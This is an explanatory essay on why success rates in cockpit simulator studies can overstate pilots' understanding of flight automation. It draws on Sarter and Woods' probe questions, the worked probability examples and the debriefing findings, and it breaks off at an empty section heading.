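# Why success rates mislead in simulator studies of human-automation interaction, and what probes and debriefings reveal

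## Cockpit automation, simulators and what they can measure

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people work with machines that carry out part of a task on their own. Much of the early evidence comes from airline cockpits. Computers took over a large share of the flying during the 1980s, and airlines already had simulators in which researchers could watch pilots work. In a typical study, each pilot flies a simulated flight that includes a requirement, such as crossing a certain point at a certain altitude. The success rate is the share of pilots whose aircraft meet the requirement.

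Success rates are simple to collect but easy to misread. Because the automation does most of the flying, a pilot can bring the aircraft to the right altitude either by understanding the system or by memorising a sequence of button presses without being able to say why it works.

In *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), a working group drawn from American regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions credited cockpit automation with a significant part in the lowest accident rate commercial aviation had ever had. The group also cited a 1996 Federal Aviation Administration review that had found weaknesses in how crews managed the automation and kept track of their situation.

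### The parts of the system

The autopilot moves the control surfaces to control the aircraft's direction and pitch (the angle of the nose). The autothrottle sets engine thrust. Both can follow a route and vertical profile stored in the flight management system (FMS), a computer that pilots program through a keyboard and a small screen. They can also follow individual targets for speed, heading, altitude or rate of climb, which pilots dial into the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons in front of them.

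The buttons on that panel select the mode, which determines which targets the automation pursues and how. Short labels on the main attitude display, called flight mode annunciations, show which modes are active and which are armed, or ready to take over when a condition is met. There are many modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways of changing altitude alone on the Boeing 737-300.

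### One descent in three modes

Suppose an airliner is cruising at 29,000 feet when a controller clears it down to 10,000. The route in the FMS requires it to cross a certain point on the way at or above 12,000 feet. The pilot sets the altitude window on the mode control panel to 10,000. What the aircraft does next depends on the mode.

In Vertical Navigation, the mode that follows the stored profile, the aircraft stays level until a point the computer has calculated, then descends along the programmed path and meets the restriction. The 10,000 feet in the window is only a lower limit. In Level Change, the aircraft descends straight to 10,000 feet, and the restriction in the computer has no effect. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quoted a Boeing 757 captain who reported this problem to NASA's incident-reporting system in February 2007. He had descended in flight level change, the 757's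 version of the mode, which did not enforce the altitude restrictions further along the route.

The third possibility is Vertical Speed, in which the pilot also picks a rate of descent and the aircraft holds it down to 10,000 feet, again regardless of the stored profile. If the rate is so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the automation switches to Level Change without any pilot input. The annunciation changes, and the rate of descent may change dramatically with it. A less dramatic automatic switch, to Altitude Hold, occurs when the aircraft levels off at the end of any of these descents.

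Sarter and Woods describe an airliner in which pilots enter both vertical speed and descent angle through the same window, where 2,500 feet a minute and 2.5 degrees look almost alike. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed, a 2.5-degree descent is roughly 600 feet a minute, about a quarter of 2,500.

Sometimes a pilot's action activates a different mode from the one it normally would. An Indian Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 after its pilot selected a lower altitude. The aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, so the selection also activated a mode called Open Descent. The engines went to idle, the aircraft pitched down to hold its speed, and any altitude constraints in the computer no longer applied. As Sarter and Woods reconstruct it, the pilot did not know he was within 200 feet of the previous target, had no reason to expect a mode change,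 and so may not have been watching the mode annunciations. The crew did not discover what had happened until ten seconds before impact.

### The pilot as supervisor

A pilot in such a cockpit mostly supervises the automation, which means instructing it, monitoring what it does and stepping in when plans change or something goes wrong. Research for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) suggested that the automation's high reliability makes monitoring harder.

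The supervisor needs mode awareness, which Sarter and Woods define as the ability to track and anticipate the behaviour of the automation. Anticipation matters most for measurement. A pilot who reads "Vertical Speed" off the display knows the current mode, but a pilot with mode awareness also expects the switch to Level Change if the descent is too steep. Sarter and Woods kept both parts of the definition in a later simulator study, *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000), and added that a lack of mode awareness is not simply a pilot problem. The Flight Safety Foundation advises that pilots should be able to state at any moment what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing it, and what they planned for it to do next.

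Anticipation depends on a mental model, the pilot's own account of how the automation works, which may be incomplete or wrong. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation on Boeing's mode awareness programme, shows the mental model and the state of the airplane as two sides of an equation with a question mark over it. One common mismatch is in how the whole system is structured. Engineers regard the mode control panel and the FMS keyboard as two ways into one integrated system, but the pilots whom Sarter and Woods surveyed and observed tended to treat the panel as a separate system, which they could "escape" to when programming became too complicated or time ran short.

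Researchers call it an automation surprise when the aircraft does something the crew did not expect. In one case, which involved no equipment failure, a 737-300 crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller held them at 29,000 and they left 31,000 in the computer. The aircraft did not begin its descent when it should have, and by the time the crew had worked out why, their airspeed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. They started the descent themselves, and the FMS took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to regain the planned path, which set off an air traffic control alert and pushed the speed up to its limit.

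*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. Of the pilots with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55 per cent agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Wiener summarised what he heard in three questions: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" A pilot needs mode awareness to answer the first and third. The second requires a mental model good enough to explain the automation's behaviour, but a pilot can fly many flights without having to answer it.

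Sarter and Woods then asked 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe their surprises in detail. They sent out 887 questionnaires and got 135 back. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded, and another 38 concerned the logic by which Vertical Navigation computes and flies its path. The reports are a good guide to the kinds of surprises that happen on the line, and the researchers used them to design their experiment, but the response rate of about 15 per cent is too low to show reliably how often those surprises happen.

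### Simulators and the second seat

That experiment ran on a part-task trainer, a simulator that reproduces only the portion of the job a trainee needs to practise. The 737-300 trainer had all the relevant instruments and a working FMS, but it did not move, and pilots could not fly it by hand below 1,000 feet. A full-mission simulator adds motion and a view out of the window, and lets a crew fly a whole trip in real time. Sarter and Woods decided against one because access was expensive and because motion and the view had little to do with understanding the FMS.

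The choice between a part-task trainer and a full-mission simulator affects what a researcher can ask. Instructors on a part-task trainer often stop to ask questions and correct mistakes, so a researcher can have pilots explain themselves there without the session seeming unusual to them. The same interruptions would spoil a full-mission session, which is valuable because it runs like a real flight. However, a part-task study may make pilots look more capable than they would be in flight. Sarter and Woods told their pilots not to hurry because speed didn't matter to the study, but an approach controller is unlikely to tell pilots to take their time.

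The expense of simulator studies also keeps samples small. The researcher Hansman, commenting in Inside Science on a study of 16 pilots, called that number reasonable because high-fidelity simulator experiments are costly and difficult to run. Success rates from groups this small have wide margins of error.

Airliners have two pilots, so a crew's success may not show what each pilot understands. If the first pilot selects the wrong mode and the second corrects it, the flight still succeeds. A partner's presence can also keep a pilot from revealing what they don't know. Sarter and Woods watched ten crews learn the 737-300. Six crews paired a pilot who already knew a computerised cockpit with one who did not, and the newcomers sometimes kept their questions to themselves because they felt they were slowing the session down.

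Researchers therefore often fill the second seat with a confederate, a pilot who works for the experimenter. In the Sarter and Woods experiment, a flight instructor handled the duties of the non-flying pilot and played the air traffic controller. A confederate can give every participant the same amount of help, or no help at all, and can create problems at planned moments. During one climb the instructor pulled on the control column, which overrode the active mode, and the participant had to work out whether the aircraft would still level off at the altitude on the panel. However, the results describe a single pilot beside an unhelpful colleague, and a real crew might catch more of the errors.

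### Outcome, process and understanding

In the earlier example of the descent with the restriction at 12,000 feet, an outcome measure records only whether the aircraft crossed the point at or above that altitude. A process measure records how the pilot got there, including which modes they used, in what order and how early, what they said, and where they looked. Researchers cannot record understanding directly, so they infer it from what pilots predict, how they explain events, and what they do when the situation changes.

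In a study of 16 pilots reported by Inside Science, researchers introduced simple failures of the airspeed, altitude and heading instruments. According to Casner, whose team ran the study, the pilots were fairly good at noticing that something was wrong but not so good at investigating it. If the researchers had scored only detection, they would have missed the pilots' weaker performance at investigating.

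Pilots can succeed or fail at a task with or without understanding the automation, and one item in the Sarter and Woods experiment produced all four combinations. Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each of 20 pilots how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward to takeoff power, so a pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or the levers will advance again.

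| | Understood the autothrottle | Did not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct procedure** | 3 pilots disconnected it and gave the right reason | 1 pilot disconnected it because he believed that was standard procedure |
| **Incorrect procedure** | 3 pilots could describe its modes but did not apply the knowledge | 13 pilots left it connected, or were unsure, and did not know how it behaves during takeoff |

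These were spoken answers, and the pilots might do better or worse in a moving aircraft. Still, the number who count as competent depends on the measure. Of the 20 pilots, 4 were competent judging by the procedure, 6 judging by knowledge of the autothrottle, and only 3 judging by both. The lower left cell shows what psychologists call inert knowledge, which is facts that a person can recite but fails to use when they matter.

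The upper right cell is a problem for success rates because it holds what might be called inadvertent compliance, in which a pilot meets a scenario's requirement without intending to or without understanding why the action worked. The term seems to have no established source in the aviation literature and is only a description here. Sarter and Woods describe the second kind without naming it when they write of pilots who use "recipes" and cannot always explain why an input had the desired result. The pilot who disconnected the autothrottle out of habit is an example. The first kind is closer to luck. A pilot in the descent above might believe the aircraft is in Level Change, forget the restriction, and cross the point at a legal altitude because Vertical Navigation was still engaged. The outcome measure gives that pilot the same score as one who planned the whole descent.

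Inadvertent compliance is easy to confuse with uninformed consent, which means approving an action that the automation proposes without noticing that it conflicts with one's own goal or instruction. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while answering controllers' clearances. Each descent contained a conflict, because either the clearance asked for incompatible things or the automation carried it out inappropriately. Pilots often failed to spot the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the automation's action go ahead. They were most likely to miss a faulty execution when the automation did more than they expected.

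In both uninformed consent and inadvertent compliance, the pilot does not understand what the automation is doing. Uninformed consent sends the aircraft somewhere it should not go, so an outcome measure has a fair chance of detecting it unless someone intervenes later. With inadvertent compliance, the aircraft still goes exactly where the scenario requires, so the researcher records a success.

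## What a success rate can and cannot show

It is tempting to treat a successful flight as proof of a competent pilot. Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, take that step in one of their examples: the airplane met the altitude and airspeed constraints at a waypoint, and thus the pilot attended to and understood what influences the flight path. For the descent with the 12,000-foot restriction, the reasoning needs three premises:

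1. The aircraft crossed the point at or above 12,000 feet.
2. It did so because of something the pilot did.
3. The pilot did it because he or she correctly expected how the automation would respond.

An outcome measure shows only that the aircraft was high enough. Researchers who conclude from it that the pilot understood the automation assume that a pilot who misunderstood it would have failed.

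Completing a scenario successfully may not show that pilots understood what happened. In *Beyond Automation Surprises*, Nikolic and Sarter (2005) traced how pilots in a simulator coped with disturbances to their flight path. Overall the pilots completed the scenario successfully, but they rarely diagnosed a disturbance, partly because of gaps in their knowledge and partly because time was short. A pilot in a hurry may be right to fix the flight path first and look for the cause later, so some of them might have been able to explain what happened, but we can't tell which ones from their success.

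### Ways to succeed without understanding

The simplest way to succeed without understanding the automation is to follow a memorised procedure, which works until conditions change. One pilot, for example, would have disconnected the autothrottle only because he thought doing so was standard. The 737-300 course that Sarter and Woods observed taught "recipes" for individual tasks and ended with a four-hour simulator check on tasks such as entering a flight plan and setting up a holding pattern.

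*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) quotes an account of the Airbus A320 crash near Strasbourg, in which the pilots apparently wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. A setting of "-33" would have given them that angle in one mode, but in the active mode it gave them a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft hit mountainous terrain several miles short of the airport. In a simulator session that began in the angle mode, the same setting would have worked whether or not the pilot checked the mode.

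Sometimes the automation corrects the pilot's mistake. When a climb is too steep, for example, it protects the airspeed by switching from Vertical Speed to Level Change. Eleven of the 20 pilots in the Sarter and Woods experiment could not say what would happen in that case. All eleven could still have passed a test in which they flew the climb and were scored only on airspeed and final altitude.

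The other pilot can do the same. Eight of the 20 engaged the approach mode, which follows radio beams down to the runway, without first lowering the altitude on the mode control panel. They were surprised when the aircraft stayed level. The instructor in the second seat was there to set altitudes on the participant's command. A more helpful colleague might have lowered the altitude unasked, and all eight approaches would then have started normally.

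Pilots can also fall back on a simpler mode. Early in the flight, the experimenters asked each pilot to join a line running outward from a radio beacon. Lateral Navigation, the mode that follows the programmed route, flies only towards a waypoint, so a pilot must first create one on the line to use this mode. A simpler mode on the panel tracks the line directly. Thirteen of the 14 pilots with experience on the aircraft chose the simpler mode, yet half of the 14 had difficulty doing the task with Lateral Navigation. The simpler mode was a good choice, since at low altitude the panel is faster to use and keeps the pilot's eyes up, but succeeding with it does not show whether the pilot could have used Lateral Navigation.

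Two errors can cancel out. This example is invented, because the literature covered here contains no documented case. A pilot plans to lose 6,000 feet in the four minutes before an altitude restriction, at 1,500 feet a minute. He forgets to lower the altitude on the panel, which keeps the aircraft in cruise (pilots reported this mistake to Sarter and Woods), and when he finds the cause, only three minutes remain. He then selects Vertical Speed and accidentally dials in 2,000 feet a minute. The aircraft loses 6,000 feet in those three minutes and crosses the point at the right altitude. The late start alone would have left him 1,500 feet too high, and the wrong rate alone would have taken him 2,000 feet too low.

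Finally, the scenario may leave time for mistakes. When asked how to leave the approach mode once the aircraft was following the beams, seven of the 20 pilots named at least one method that works and at least one that does not. In an unhurried session, such a pilot can press the wrong button, see that nothing has changed and try another. There is no time for a second attempt when a controller orders an immediate turn to avoid a collision.

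### How many of the successful pilots understood?

Let u be the share of pilots who understand the automation, a the success rate among those pilots, and b the success rate among the rest. The overall success rate S is then:

S = u·a + (1 − u)·b

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 80 per cent of pilots meet a restriction, and that the success rate is 95 per cent with understanding and 70 per cent without it. Solving for u gives:

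u = (S − b) / (a − b) = (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.40

So only 40 per cent of the pilots understand the automation. They contribute 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 of the overall success rate of 0.80, or 47.5 per cent of the successes, so more than half of the successes come from pilots who do not understand it. For any one pilot, a success raises the probability of understanding from 40 per cent to only 47.5 per cent.

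In a new situation where the recipe no longer applies and the automation does not help, the same pilots might have a = 0.90 and b = 0.10. The success rate falls to 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.42, although the pilots know as much as before. A success is also much stronger evidence of understanding, because about 86 per cent of successes (0.36 of 0.42) now come from pilots who understand. The strength of this evidence depends on the ratio of a to b, which is about 1.4 in the original scenario and 9 in the new one.

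A researcher who knows only S cannot calculate u, because the equation contains three unknowns. The table keeps S at 80 per cent and a at 95 per cent and changes only b.

| Success rate without understanding (b) | Share who understand (u) | Success rate in the new situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 77% |
| 50% | 67% | 63% |
| 70% | 40% | 42% |
| 79% | 6% | 15% |

All four groups have the same score in the original scenario. To tell them apart, a researcher needs either a separate measure of understanding or a scenario in which pilots who lack it usually fail.

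In the Sarter and Woods experiment, fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but in the same session only five could name both of the main mode annunciations to expect during takeoff. The two results are not fully comparable, because the pilots carried out the routine tasks but only described the annunciations.

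*The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* reports on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

A group of pilots also has no single u. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19 to 86 per cent, depending on the event. An estimate of u for one function of the automation may therefore not hold for another.

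### What 20 pilots can establish

So far S has been an exact number. A simulator study only estimates it, which adds a separate source of error. Suppose 16 of 20 pilots succeed. Wilson's method, which suits small samples better than the usual textbook formula, gives a 95 per cent interval of:

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.80, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 58 to 92 per cent. Even if all 20 pilots had succeeded, the lower limit would be only about 84 per cent.

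The uncertainty is greater for u, the share of pilots who understand the automation. Even if a researcher knew that a was exactly 0.95 and b exactly 0.70, an S of 92 per cent would mean that about 88 per cent of pilots understand the automation, and an S of 70 per cent or less would be compatible with none doing so. So with 16 successes in 20, u could be anywhere from zero to 88 per cent. With 160 successes in 200, the range for S narrows to 74–85 per cent, and the range for u to roughly 16–60 per cent.

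More pilots would narrow these ranges further, but only because the example treats a and b as known. If b is unknown, researchers could estimate S almost exactly from 10,000 pilots and still be unable to tell which row of the table applies.

### Failing despite understanding

Pilots who understand the automation sometimes fail too, which is why a is below 1 in the example. In the Sarter and Woods experiment, seven pilots entered a new target but forgot to engage the mode that would pursue it, a total of 11 times. In seven of the 11 cases, they had made every required entry but activated no mode. The layout may have contributed, since pilots type targets on the FMS keyboard but activate Vertical and Lateral Navigation with buttons on the panel. However, five of the seven pilots were still finishing their training on the aircraft, so limited knowledge may also partly explain some of the omissions.

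According to the Flight Safety Foundation, most FMS errors are unintentional. It distinguishes slips, such as entering the wrong waypoint, from lapses, such as leaving one out. It quotes a pilot who had not properly checked the rest of an approach in the FMS. The crew realised that something was wrong only when the aircraft crossed a waypoint and did not start descending. An outcome measure gives that crew the same score as a crew that does not know how the FMS starts a descent.

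The simulator can cause failures of its own. When Sarter and Woods ran their survey, three slightly different versions of the FMS software were in use. Pilots sent in 54 reports of data entry problems, most often because the computer had rejected a new crossing restriction whose required format differed between versions. A pilot who knows which restriction to enter could fail in a simulator because it runs a different version from his own aircraft. Sarter and Woods also sped up their simulated aircraft during quiet stretches to save time. They do not report that this misled anyone, but a pilot who judges when to descend by the clock could start down too late.

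In the invented example, pilots who understand the automation account for 10 per cent of the failures. If an awkward keyboard reduced these pilots' success rate from 95 to 80 per cent, overall success would fall from 80 to 74 per cent, and their share of the failures would rise to about 31 per cent. A researcher could easily mistake the drop in overall success for a loss of understanding.

### Is correct action the best evidence available?

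Even so, one could argue that no available measure is better than correct action, because safety depends on what pilots do and the other measures have faults too. A pilot who explains the automation correctly may still have only knowledge they can state but not apply (inert knowledge). Interviewers can misjudge answers in a debriefing, and pilots can look at a display without understanding what it means.

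Mumaw and Billman give the best support for this argument. They suggest that appropriate control actions may be the "gold standard" for evaluating attention and awareness, because such actions "reveal no breaks in the chain" from looking at an indication, through awareness, understanding and projection, to action.

Their example concerns two versions of Vertical Navigation on the Boeing 747-400. In VNAV PTH the aircraft starts its programmed descent on time, but in VNAV ALT it stays at its cruising altitude. If the mode changes to VNAV ALT during cruise, an aware pilot should change it back before the descent is due. In an experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, four of 20 pilots made sure in time that the aircraft was in VNAV PTH. The aircraft was still flying normally, so a pilot had little reason to intervene without knowing what VNAV ALT would do. If the experimenters had ended the session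 in cruise and scored only the altitude, all 20 would have passed.

This is a good case for scoring carefully chosen actions, but it gives little support to success rates in general. Changing the mode was strong evidence of understanding because few pilots would have done it without knowing why. The pilot who would have disconnected the autothrottle out of habit also chose the correct action, but without understanding why it was correct. Even in the 747 experiment, a pilot who had learned to look for the letters "VNAV PTH" before every descent could have passed without knowing what they meant.

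Mumaw and Billman write that a correct action should make an evaluator "fairly confident" about the earlier steps, but they recommend measuring those steps as well. They ask whether the pilot understood how the mode change would alter the aircraft's behaviour. The experimenters had asked their pilots how each version of Vertical Navigation behaves.

Outcomes are sometimes better to score than actions. Mumaw and Billman prefer to score the flight path when several courses of action are acceptable. A researcher who accepted only one of the five ways of changing altitude on a 737-300 would fail pilots who had sensibly chosen another. But when pilots can meet a requirement in many ways, they also have more ways to meet it without understanding, so the waypoint constraints are a weak basis for the conclusion about understanding that Mumaw and Billman draw from them.

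Outcomes are easier to defend as evidence of understanding when a pilot succeeds repeatedly. Mosier argues that in an electronic cockpit, pilots get accurate results mainly by keeping modes, settings and displays consistent with one another. If that is right, a pilot who keeps succeeding is probably reasoning well. With the invented figures of 95 and 70 per cent, five successes out of five would raise the probability that a pilot understands from 40 to about 75 per cent. The calculation assumes that the five results are independent, so the scenarios have to differ enough that a pilot cannot pass them all by repeating one memorised procedure.

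### When outcomes are enough

Outcomes are enough when the tested situations represent the ones that matter. Suppose an airline wants to know how often its crews will meet a particular restriction on a particular arrival. If it tests enough ordinary crews with the usual equipment, traffic and time pressure, the success rate estimates that frequency. The airline doesn't need to know u, because a and b will be the same in regular service as in the test.

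Rare but important situations are harder to represent in a study than common ones. Suppose the new situation in the invented example arises on one flight in 100. Success across all flights is then 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.42, or 79.6 per cent, which no simulator study could distinguish from 80. Yet the rare flight may be the dangerous one. Sarter and Woods found that pilots had most difficulty in urgent situations that seldom arise in normal service. Researchers should include such situations deliberately and report the success rate for each one separately, since an average would hide them.

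No set of scenarios can cover every situation. Boeing researchers quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation estimated in 2004 that a typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, and pilots must also cope with the ways those modes combine and change. A success rate doesn't show how pilots would handle an untested combination, unless separate evidence shows that they can work out what the automation will do.

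## Questions asked during a simulated flight

The most direct way to find out whether pilots can predict what the automation will do is to ask them. A probe question tests an operator's awareness or understanding, either during the task or after it. Researchers who ask during the flight can learn what the pilot expects before the aircraft's behavior reveals the answer, but the question may also draw the pilot's attention to something he or she would otherwise have missed.

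Sarter and Woods relied heavily on probe questions in their experiment with 20 pilots, and they based the questions on two earlier studies. They reported the experiment to NASA in 1993 and published it in a journal in 1994.

### What the survey and the training sessions suggested

Sarter and Woods surveyed 737-300 pilots, asking for ratings as well as descriptions of surprises. Forty-five per cent of the pilots agreed that the FMS still had modes and features they did not understand. More experienced pilots were much more confident. Sixty-seven per cent of those with at least 1,200 hours on the line disagreed with the statement, compared with 28 per cent of those with fewer.

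Six reports concerned pilots who could not leave the approach mode when they needed to. In one case, a controller suddenly told a crew on final descent to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees left. They tried Altitude Hold and Heading Select, but neither replaced the approach mode, so they switched off all the automation.

In the second study, researchers observed ten crews learning the 737-300 over 15 training sessions. In the early sessions, pilots struggled with basics such as how to format data entries or which page held a piece of information. By the last sessions, they could operate the system, and their errors and questions were mostly about how its parts worked together. Some could describe what the autothrottle does in a normal takeoff but had difficulty applying that knowledge to an aborted one. In discussions with the instructor, pilots could not always explain why an input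 had produced the result they wanted.

Both studies could miss gaps in understanding. Pilots could report only surprises they had experienced, and a training session exposed a misconception only if the right situation came up. Sarter and Woods therefore designed a flight in which every pilot would face the situations that had caused trouble.

### Asking without stopping the flight

Fourteen of the 20 pilots had flown computerised cockpits in airline service, for about 1,000 hours on average. The other six were finishing their training on the aircraft. Each pilot flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in the 737-300 part-task trainer, with the instructor in the second seat. An observer behind them introduced failures and recorded what the pilot did and said, using a sheet prepared in advance that set out the ways the flight might unfold.

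Sarter and Woods based each question on a problem found in the earlier studies. During a climb, for example, they asked which other modes the pilot could use and what Vertical Speed mode would do if the climb rate was too steep. Before takeoff, the instructor set a pointer on the engine display to the wrong thrust value, and the pilot had to say whether the autothrottle would follow the pointer or the value in the computer. Whenever the aircraft was about to level off or otherwise change its behaviour, the experimenters asked which mode annunciations the pilot expected to see.

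Sarter and Woods asked most of these questions in quiet phases, while the simulated aircraft kept flying, and saved a few general ones for before or after the flight. Some questions concerned hypothetical events that would have taken too long to simulate. The researchers wanted pilots to apply their knowledge to a particular flight, with its own clearance, altitude and active modes, because the same question in a classroom would mainly test recall.

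Pilots were also asked why they had chosen a mode. When a controller ordered an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet because of traffic, 79 per cent of the experienced pilots programmed it in Vertical Navigation, while five of the six trainees used Level Change. The experienced pilots gave reasons that a record of their button presses would not have contained: at that altitude they had enough time to program the descent, and switching to another mode and back would have made it harder to keep track of the active modes and targets.

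Sarter and Woods concluded from the pilots' choices that newly trained pilots tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the situation. Their figures give this little support. Five of the six trainees chose the more automated method when joining a line from a radio beacon, but five chose the less automated one in the unplanned descent, and all six chose the less automated one in an earlier climb.

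### Routine tasks and harder questions

Although fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with most of the routine tasks, more than 14 showed deficiencies on seven harder items:

- abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on
- predicting the mode annunciations during takeoff
- predicting when the go-around mode, which flies the aircraft away from an abandoned landing, becomes available
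- leaving the approach mode once the aircraft is following the radio beams
- explaining how the automation controls speed in two kinds of Vertical Navigation descent
- saying where each of those descents ends
- describing what happens if the glideslope, the beam that provides vertical guidance to the runway, fails

How bad these results look depends partly on whether partial answers count as correct. Sarter and Woods give enough detail to separate partial answers from complete ones for three of the items.

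| Question | Complete answer | Partly right | Nothing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which main annunciations appear during takeoff? | 5 named both | 12 named one | 3 named neither |
| When does the go-around mode become available? | 5 knew the altitude | 8 knew only that it depends on altitude | 7 did not know or were wrong |
| How can a pilot leave the approach mode? | 3 knew all three ways | 10 knew at least one way | 7 knew none |

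If only complete answers count, 5, 5 and 3 pilots pass. If partial answers also count, 17, 13 and 13 do. Sarter and Woods evidently used the strict standard. They must have done the same for the question about the end of the Vertical Navigation descents, where 12 pilots knew the answer for one kind of descent and 9 for the other. At most 11 pilots missed each half of that question, so more than 14 could have failed only if missing either half was enough to fail.

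A strict standard makes sense for only some of these questions. A pilot who cannot recall the exact altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available may still look for the annunciation at about the right time. But a pilot who expects the mode as soon as the aircraft picks up the glideslope, as three pilots did, may count on it before it is available.

Line experience made a major difference on only three tasks in the session, none of them among the seven harder items. About 1,000 hours of flying had apparently not closed these gaps. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots can work around what they don't understand by keeping to a few familiar methods, and may not realise the gap is there. After the flight, one participant told them, "I never knew that I did not know this."

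They call this miscalibration, meaning that people misjudge how much they know. The experienced pilots' confidence in the survey also suggests miscalibration, but only indirectly. The survey and the experiment involved different groups, and a pilot can reasonably say that he understands the FMS without claiming he can answer every question about it.

### The takeoff abandoned at 40 knots

A pilot who abandons a takeoff at 40 knots must pull back the thrust levers and disconnect the autothrottle. Otherwise the autothrottle will push the levers forward again, because it controls them until 64 knots, when the annunciation changes to "THR HOLD".

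When the experimenters asked how they would abandon the takeoff, 16 of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection and described only pulling the throttles back, applying reverse thrust and braking manually. The experimenters asked the other four why the disconnection was necessary and found that one thought it was merely standard procedure.

The experimenters then asked the 16 directly whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle. Three realised they had missed a step. Two were unsure and suggested holding the levers back by hand, "just in case". Sarter and Woods report no change of mind among the other 11.

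By asking the open question first, the experimenters found out what pilots would remember without help, as they must on a runway. The direct question then let them distinguish pilots who had forgotten the step from those who lacked the knowledge. If they had asked the direct question first, seven pilots instead of four would probably have answered correctly, and the experimenters could not have told which of the seven would have thought of the autothrottle unaided.

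Three of the pilots who omitted the step could describe what the autothrottle does during takeoff. They are probably the same three who corrected themselves, although Sarter and Woods do not say so. This is the inert knowledge mentioned earlier, a term Sarter and Woods take from research on education. Pilots who know that the levers will advance but don't think of it when they abandon a takeoff need to practice abandoned takeoffs, rather than receive the instruction that would help pilots who never learned it. A written test on the autothrottle would not reveal this problem.

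The two pilots who said they would hold the levers back later defended their answer, arguing that this would stop the levers from advancing. Sarter and Woods doubted that they would do it in practice, because a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the experiment because the pilots only described the procedure. In an actual takeoff, a pilot with a hand on the levers might feel them push forward and respond correctly without having known in advance, or might be too busy with the reason for stopping to notice.

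Sarter and Woods treat the pilots' answers as behaviour in their discussion, and in a companion paper on mode awareness they write that pilots "did not disengage the autothrottles", although the takeoff had not taken place. The answers are strong evidence of what the pilots knew and could recall in a cockpit, but much weaker evidence of how many would have failed to stop the aircraft.

### The approach mode and the lost glideslope

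Once the aircraft was following both radio beams towards San Francisco, the experimenters asked how the pilot would leave the approach mode if a controller ordered a new heading and altitude. Three methods work: pressing the go-around buttons, switching off the autopilot and both flight directors (which display steering guidance), or retuning a radio.

Many of the pilots' other suggestions would have failed. Six pilots thought pressing the approach button a second time would cancel the mode. Five expected Altitude Hold or another vertical mode to replace it, and four expected a lateral mode such as Heading Select to do so. The crew in the survey had tried Altitude Hold and Heading Select in a real aircraft, so these answers at least resemble what pilots do under pressure.

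It is uncertain how many pilots named a method that would fail. Sarter and Woods give the number as seven in their results but 14 in their discussion. Adding the seven pilots who knew no procedure would give 14, but having no method is different from having a wrong one. A pilot who knows he has no method may switch everything off at once, while one with a wrong method will probably try it first.

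The experimenters actually caused the glideslope failure in the simulation, switching off the signal at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope indicator and the flight director bars disappeared from the main attitude display, a warning flag appeared only on the standby instrument, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. The observer did not time them, so there is no figure for how common such delays were.

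When the pilots had noticed, the experimenters asked them about the consequences, and 54 per cent answered correctly. Only 15 per cent knew what would be different below 1,500 feet, where both autopilots disconnect, and 23 per cent could answer neither question. These percentages cannot be shares of 20 pilots, because every percentage would then be a multiple of 5. They fit 7, 2 and 3 out of 13, which suggests that only 13 pilots answered. If so, "more than 14 pilots" cannot literally be true of this item, and Sarter and Woods may have meant more than 70 per cent of those they asked.

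### How far the results can be trusted

Sarter and Woods did not film the sessions. They explain that airline pilots and their unions were unlikely to have agreed to it, and they argue that a well-prepared observer is more useful than hours of footage. An observer who knows the FMS can recognise a significant answer, but the same person also had to operate the failures, and the researchers mention no second scorer. Without a recording, nobody could recheck how the observer had classified a hesitant or ambiguous answer.

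The sample was also small, so the percentages are imprecise. By Wilson's method, 4 correct answers out of 20 give a 95 per cent interval of about 8 to 42 per cent. The pilots were volunteers, and six had not finished their training. All the answers concern one aircraft type, with the displays and training courses of the early 1990s, so the percentages should not be applied to pilots today.

Earlier questions may also have affected how pilots answered later ones. A pilot who has just said which annunciation he expects will probably look for it, and after three or four such questions he may start watching the annunciations more closely than he would on an ordinary flight. Sarter and Woods could not measure this effect because they had no group that flew the same route without questions. It would tend to make the pilots look more aware than usual, so the true gaps could be larger than those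 observed.

### Freezing the simulation or leaving it running

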